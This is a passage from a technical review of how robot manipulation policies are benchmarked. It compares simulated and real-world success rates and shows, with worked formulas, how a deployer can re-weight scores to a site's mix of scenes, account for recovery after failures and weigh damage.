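A new object in a simulator needs a 3D model with a surface texture and a simplified shape for calculating contact. It may also need a working grasp, so that the test can be passed. Fei and colleagues name manual design as one of the limits on earlier robustness tests. Large collections of objects also make benchmarks take up more storage. The software packages that Choi and colleagues prepared range from 4.7 GB for RLBench to 35.6 GB for RoboCasa, a collection of kitchen scenes.

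A lack of 3D object models can explain why tests with new shapes are scarce, but not much about why tests with moved or recoloured objects are, since those usually require only a different number in the scene file. The LIBERO-PRO package is only slightly larger than LIBERO's, at 6.2 GB compared with 6.0 GB. A more serious obstacle is that benchmarks require conflicting versions of the same software, and authors may have to work out undocumented settings for each one. Choi and colleagues built their tool to remove this work, though they have not yet checked LIBERO-PRO's results against other code.

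Researchers also disagree about which changes are fair. Jiang and colleagues keep their changes inside the training range, while LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus deliberately go beyond the ordinary test conditions. Both choices are reasonable, but the disagreement lets an author dismiss a bad result by saying the test required something the policy had never learned.

Research groups use the label "out-of-distribution" for different tests, so the label alone does not show what a paper tested. *When Absolute State Fails* uses it even for a position a bottle's width from a familiar one. Gao and colleagues found the same inconsistency in older work, where each group designed its own test conditions and usually gave little explanation for them.

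Disagreement about what makes a test fair makes results harder to combine, but it probably prevents few tests, since groups that disagree have each built their own. A paper can also avoid most of the dispute by reporting success inside and outside the training range separately.

### Training RL on many scenes

To succeed in varied scenes, an RL policy usually has to practise in them, which can slow learning or stop it almost completely, as happened in CausalWorld when every property varied at once. Imitation learning does not have this problem in the same form.

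Abuelsamen describes similar trouble with robot hands. In Bi-DexHands, a simulated benchmark with two hands, PPO failed when one policy had to learn four or twenty tasks together. In RoboPianist, where two simulated hands play the piano, a policy trained on one song scored about 0.7 out of 1 on a measure that combines correct and missed notes. When the policy was trained on 16 songs, its score on the same song fell almost to zero. These are changes of task, which are harder than a moved cube, so they show a more severe form of the problem.

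Varied training is quite feasible for simpler tasks, as Liu and colleagues showed with pick-and-place, and with fast simulators it takes much less computing time than it did when CausalWorld appeared.

The resources needed for training explain the lack of tests only indirectly. A researcher can train a policy in one scene and run it in 20 others without further training. But the resources required limit training, so the results would often be poor, which gives the researcher less reason to publish them.

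### Which causes simulation removes

A simulator removes most of the labour and checks success automatically, so the people running a test no longer have to agree on whether an attempt succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the cup, and one of the three counted it as a success. Simulation also makes it practical to run large numbers of attempts, which narrows the confidence intervals.

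Simulation keeps the scene fixed much better than a laboratory does, though not perfectly. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same LIBERO policy on computers with different processors, the simulated states diverged in all ten tasks, and this sometimes changed whether an attempt succeeded. Choi and colleagues' results show that undocumented settings remain a problem. RL practice takes fewer resources in simulation, but learning from varied scenes is still difficult. New objects are also harder to add than in a physical laboratory, which can simply buy another cup.

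Simulation doesn't change researchers' habits, the reward for reporting a familiar number or disagreement over which tests are fair. LIBERO is a good case for judging how much these matter, because its altered versions are free, about the same size as the original and, with enough parallel copies, should run in well under an hour. Of the 551 LIBERO papers since 2023, those written after the altered versions appeared in October 2025 could have included such a test, and most would have if the time and money needed to run tests were the main obstacle. Few did, which suggests that incentives and setup work matter more in simulation. On physical robots, the time and money that attempts take are a much stronger explanation.

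Researchers cannot move all the testing into simulators either, because a policy's simulated score may be very different from its score on the real robot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and in 47 of 50 attempts at the same task on a real arm. Combining the two kinds of test can reduce the number of physical attempts by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but not when they are unrelated.

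## What does a benchmark score tell someone who wants to deploy the robot?

A company that wants to use a robot needs to know how often it will succeed at the company's own site. A benchmark score estimates the average success rate over the benchmark's own mix of scenes. Gläßer and colleagues write this out for their randomly generated shelves:

μ = E_s[θ_s]

Here θ_s is the robot's true success rate on shelf s, and E_s is the average over all the shelves the generator can produce, weighted equally. In a real warehouse, some arrangements turn up every day and others never do, so the robot's average success rate there can be very different.

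### Re-weighting a score to a site

If a benchmark publishes a separate success rate for each kind of scene, a deployer can redo the average with the site's own proportions:

site success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Each s is the success rate in one kind of scene, and each w is the share of attempts at the site that involve it. Suppose a policy succeeds 95 percent of the time in the training layout, 60 percent with objects moved and 85 percent with altered appearance. If these occur in 20, 50 and 30 percent of attempts, the expected success rate is

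0.20 × 95 + 0.50 × 60 + 0.30 × 85 = 19 + 30 + 25.5 = 74.5 percent

The same policy would do much better in a factory cell where 96 percent of attempts match the training layout and each of the other two kinds of scene makes up 2 percent. Its expected success rate there would be 94.1 percent.

The shelf tests show how much the mix of tasks can matter for real robots. Stretch opened 18 percent of the doors and 64 percent of the drawers, so it should succeed about 59 percent of the time in a kitchen with nine drawers for every door, and about 23 percent of the time in one with nine doors for every drawer. For Spot, the same calculation gives 86 and 73 percent. Gläßer and colleagues suggest estimating scores separately for each type of task, such as top drawers and bottom drawers, which would allow the same calculation for other sites.

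The deployer often doesn't know these proportions, but photographing the workspace at the start of each task for a few days would give a rough estimate. Small errors have a limited effect in the first example, where the estimated success rate falls by 3.5 points for every additional 10 percent of attempts that involve moved objects instead of the training layout.

A single success rate for a category as broad as "moved objects" would also be wrong for most sites, because success can depend on how far the objects have moved. In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 95 percent of attempts at two simple simulated tasks when objects could start up to 10 or 20 cm from their usual place, but in 62.5 percent when they could start up to 30 cm away.

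The calculation also assumes that changes never occur together. Suppose that at the first site, every object with an altered appearance has also been moved. If the two losses are independent, success in those attempts is

95 × (60/95) × (85/95) ≈ 54 percent

and the site's average falls from 74.5 to about 65 percent. The real figure could be lower still, as the Distracting Control Suite showed.

A benchmark may also define success differently from the deployer. Abuelsamen found 98 papers on robot hands that define success, each in a different way. One requires a grasped object to stay 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires it to stay in the hand for half a second in simulation. A score based on the second definition is little use to someone whose robot has to carry the object across a room.

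### Does a simulated score predict a real one?

Researchers can use a simulator to test a policy on many kinds of scene separately, but the scores are useful to a deployer only if they match results on a real robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, the suite behind the SimplerEnv tests. It simulates common laboratory setups so that researchers can test policies trained on real data without running them on a real robot.

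*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) compared SIMPLER's results with those from a real WidowX arm. Six imitation-trained policies each attempted every task 50 times in both settings, and people reset the scene and scored the attempts on the real arm. The table gives successes out of 50 for four of the policies on three tasks. Open π0 is an open-source reproduction of π0.

| Policy | Close drawer, simulated | Close drawer, real | Eggplant to basket, simulated | Eggplant to basket, real | Eggplant to sink, simulated | Eggplant to sink, real |
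|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 2 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open π0 | 24 | 45 | 45 | 7 | 6 | 47 |
| SuSIE | 41 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 23 | 49 | 10 | 38 | 2 | 0 |

Simulation underestimated Open π0's success rate on the sink task and overestimated it by nearly as much on the reverse task, which starts with the eggplant in the sink. Across both tasks, the policy succeeded in 51 of 100 simulated attempts and 54 of 100 real ones. An average over both tasks would have looked accurate even though the simulated score for each task was wrong.

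Some of the errors may come from the simulated copies of the scenes. Zhou and colleagues built the drawer scene and added the sink task themselves, following SIMPLER's instructions. But the basket task was already part of SIMPLER, and its results were still off by 38 successes for Open π0 and 28 for MiniVLA. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others.

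Someone choosing between policies to deploy needs the correct ranking more than the exact success rates. Researchers measure errors in a simulator's ranking with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. They then average these differences over all the policies, so a score of 0 means that the simulator's ranking is correct.

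For closing the drawer, the violation works out to

(0.66 + 0.64 + 0 + 0 + 0.72 + 0.72) / 6 ≈ 0.46

The simulator ranked SuSIE first, although three other policies did far better on the real arm. A buyer who trusted that ranking would have chosen a policy that succeeds 26 percent of the time over MiniVLA, which succeeds 98 percent of the time.

Averaging over tasks made the simulator's ranking of the models more accurate, but not its estimates of their success rates. Across the four tasks that Zhou and colleagues ran both in simulation and in the real world, the simulator correctly ranked Open π0 first and MiniVLA second. But MiniVLA succeeded in 32.5 percent of simulated attempts and 59.5 percent of real ones.

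RoboLab gives more recent evidence about rankings. Its 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks test policies trained only on DROID, a large public dataset from real robots, so no policy was trained in the simulator. Yang and colleagues compared the results with ratings from RoboArena's physical tests for the four policies that had both, and found the same order.

RoboLab and RoboArena ranked four policies in the same order. This is encouraging, but four is very few, and a random ranking would match about 4 percent of the time. The correlation between RoboLab success rates and RoboArena ratings was 0.68. RoboArena publishes Elo ratings rather than success rates, so the comparison cannot show whether π0.5, which succeeded 28 percent of the time on RoboLab, would succeed as often on a real table.

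What a deployer wants from a simulated score is the chance that the real success rate will be high enough. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in a proposal that several of them later developed into RoboLab, suggest calculating it with Bayes' rule:

P(real > θ | sim) = P(sim | real > θ) × P(real > θ) / P(sim)

Here θ is the success rate the deployer requires and "sim" is the simulated result. Suppose that a fifth of policies reach θ on a real robot, and that 70 percent of those also pass a simulated test, compared with 20 percent of the rest. For a policy that passes the test, the probability is

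(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 47 percent

Passing the test more than doubles the estimated chance that the policy will perform well enough, but the policy will still probably fall short. Researchers need records of many policies tested both ways to use the formula, and the 2025 proposal leaves those experiments to future work.

### Measuring success on the real robot

A deployer can test the robot at the site instead of in a simulator, and a system like AutoEval reduces the work. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 images of the scene, classifies each attempt as a success or failure. A second policy, trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back. Software checks the motors and alerts a person if repeated resets fail.

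AutoEval's results closely matched those of the human-run tests, with an average correlation of 0.942 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.015. For Open π0, both methods counted 7 successes on one eggplant task and 47 on the other. They agreed less well on folding a cloth, where Open π0 succeeded 12 times in 50 with AutoEval and 3 times in 50 in the human-run tests.

Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work, so a company could run hundreds of attempts in its own workspace before relying on a robot. Someone would still have to change the lighting or the objects by hand.

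### Keeping the site the same

Factories can reduce the need for generalisation by fixing the position of almost everything around the robot. In the re-weighting formula, this puts nearly all the weight on the training layout. A policy tested in only one scene may then be good enough.

Google DeepMind tested its latest vision-language-action (VLA) model, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 percent of the time.

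Brackets in a bulk bin presumably lie at different angles, and the order of parts changes, so the robot probably could not have just repeated one grasp. Apart from that variation, the published details describe one job with one kind of part, and include no separate results for moved bins, different lighting or unfamiliar parts.

The robot had also been trained for this job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved performance significantly and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. The same model's success rates on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists 93 percent for closing a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

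凤凰网科技 points out that DeepMind has not disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the 96 percent came from 25 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 80 to 99 percent, compared with 95 to 97 percent for 1,000 attempts.

The unit matters too. If 96 percent is the rate for single brackets and a container needs ten, the robot would fill only

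0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66 percent

of containers without a mistake. If it is the rate for whole containers, the robot places single brackets correctly about 99.6 percent of the time.

Even a fixed site gradually changes. In RoboLab, π0.5 had a 60 percent success rate when the camera on the robot's wrist was moved, compared with 85 percent when the external camera was moved. A carefully arranged cell could therefore lose much of its benefit if something knocks the wrist camera.

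The robot itself can also change. Zhou and colleagues ran Open π0 on the same drawer-opening task for about 11 hours, and its success rate fell after roughly eight. They attribute this to overheating motors in the inexpensive arm and now pause testing for 20 minutes every six hours. A benchmark of 50 attempts would have finished long before the drop.

### Training for variation and adapting on site

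Homes and many warehouses cannot be fixed in this way, so the policy has to handle more variation. In the first re-weighting example, if training on varied layouts raised success with moved objects from 60 to 85 percent, the site average would rise from 74.5 to 87 percent. A deployer who knows the site's mix can use this calculation to decide which kind of variation to train on first.

Alternatively, the robot can learn at the site, for example with the method in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, which combines imitation of as few as one demonstration with reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, the vision-language-action model only roughly attempts the task, and in some cases succeeds less than 5 percent of the time.

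The researchers then freeze the VLA and use RL to train a small second network that corrects each movement the VLA proposes. The robot loses a point for every time step until it succeeds, so it scores higher by finishing sooner. Because most early attempts fail, they store the successful ones separately and replay them more often. On a real two-armed robot, this improved the success rate after about six hours of practice.

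The tests with moved objects showed that this practice helps mainly near the practised positions. The researchers could extend that range without further demonstrations by gradually widening the area in which objects started. Changes that required a new way of handling the object remained difficult. The policies mostly kept the tolerance of new appearances and instructions they had gained from earlier training.

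A deployer should therefore have the robot practise with objects in the places where they will actually stand, and keep some positions at the site out of training for testing.

### Layouts that almost never occur

Even a test that matches the site's mix can miss rare layouts. Suppose one arrangement occurs once in every 500 attempts and the policy always fails on it. The chance that a test of 50 random scenes does not include it is

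0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 90 percent

A robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day would encounter this arrangement about twice a day. Randomly drawn scenes work well for estimating average performance, but testers have to set up unusual scenes deliberately to find rare failures.

The 2025 proposal by Yang, Eppner and colleagues includes a checklist for doing so. Testers vary the objects' positions, the number of objects, the textures, the lighting and the camera's position, and make the changes progressively harder. RoboLab adds a way to search for weak spots. The software runs many attempts with randomly chosen conditions, then fits a model that estimates which conditions go with success:

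p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

In this formula, θ stands for conditions such as the object's distance from the robot, and x is the outcome. Successes were most common when objects stood about half a metre from the robot's base, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the arm's reach. A deployer could use this result to decide where to put the table or where to test more thoroughly. The search covers only the conditions that testers chose to vary, so it would not find a problem with transparent objects if every test object was opaque.

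### What happens after a failure

A benchmark resets the scene after every attempt. At a real site, a failed grasp may leave the object on its side, in a corner or on the floor, and the next attempt starts from there unless someone intervenes.

Let p be the success rate from a normal scene and q the success rate from a scene left behind by a failure. If a success always restores a normal scene and nobody tidies up after failures, the long-run success rate is

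q / (1 − p + q)

With p = 95 percent and q = 20 percent, this gives

0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 80 percent

A standard benchmark reports only the 95 percent success rate and leaves out q, the chance that the robot succeeds when it starts from the scene left by a failed attempt. If the robot can never recover (q is zero), it eventually stops succeeding altogether. Researchers could estimate q by starting some test attempts from the final scenes of failed ones, which a simulator can easily store.

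Automated tests can hide these failures. Harsh contact with the scene often stopped the motors in AutoEval's tests, so the system restarted them, tried again and did not count the interrupted attempts in the score. This is reasonable for comparing policies. But if 10 of 60 attempts stop a motor and 47 of the other 50 succeed, the published rate is 94 percent, while someone using the robot sees 47 successes in 60 attempts, or 78 percent.

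AutoEval trained its reset policy on demonstrations that start from the end states of both successful and failed attempts. A deployed robot could use a similar policy to restore the scene after a failed attempt and try again, though the time this takes would reduce its output.

In their 2025 proposal, Yang and colleagues recommend recording how long each attempt takes, including any recovery, and sorting failures by type, such as missing the object, dropping it, trying to reach somewhere the robot can't, or choosing the wrong action. These records would help a deployer estimate how many people are needed to supervise a group of robots.

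### Damage

In a success rate, gently missing a cup and smashing it count equally as failures. Suppose robot A succeeds in 95 percent of attempts and breaks something in one failure out of five, while robot B succeeds in 92 percent and breaks something in one failure out of fifty. In 1,000 attempts, A fails 50 times and breaks something 10 times, while B fails 80 times but breaks something only once or twice. A would rank first on a leaderboard based on success rate, but B may well be the better choice for fragile or expensive goods.

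Successful attempts can cause damage too. In one RoboLab task, the policy dropped a milk jug on the way to the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake, but still completed the task. RoboLab therefore records wrong grasps, dropped objects and gripper collisions separately from success.

Physical tests often include protections that the deployment site may lack. Zhou and colleagues limited how far the arm could move and how hard its joints could push. They taped the drawer and the cloth to the table and covered one sink with plastic film so that the gripper would not jam. These measures let a robot run all night without supervision, but they also prevent some of the accidents a deployer needs to know about. A company that removes them would need to test again, starting with cheap copies of the objects the robot will handle.
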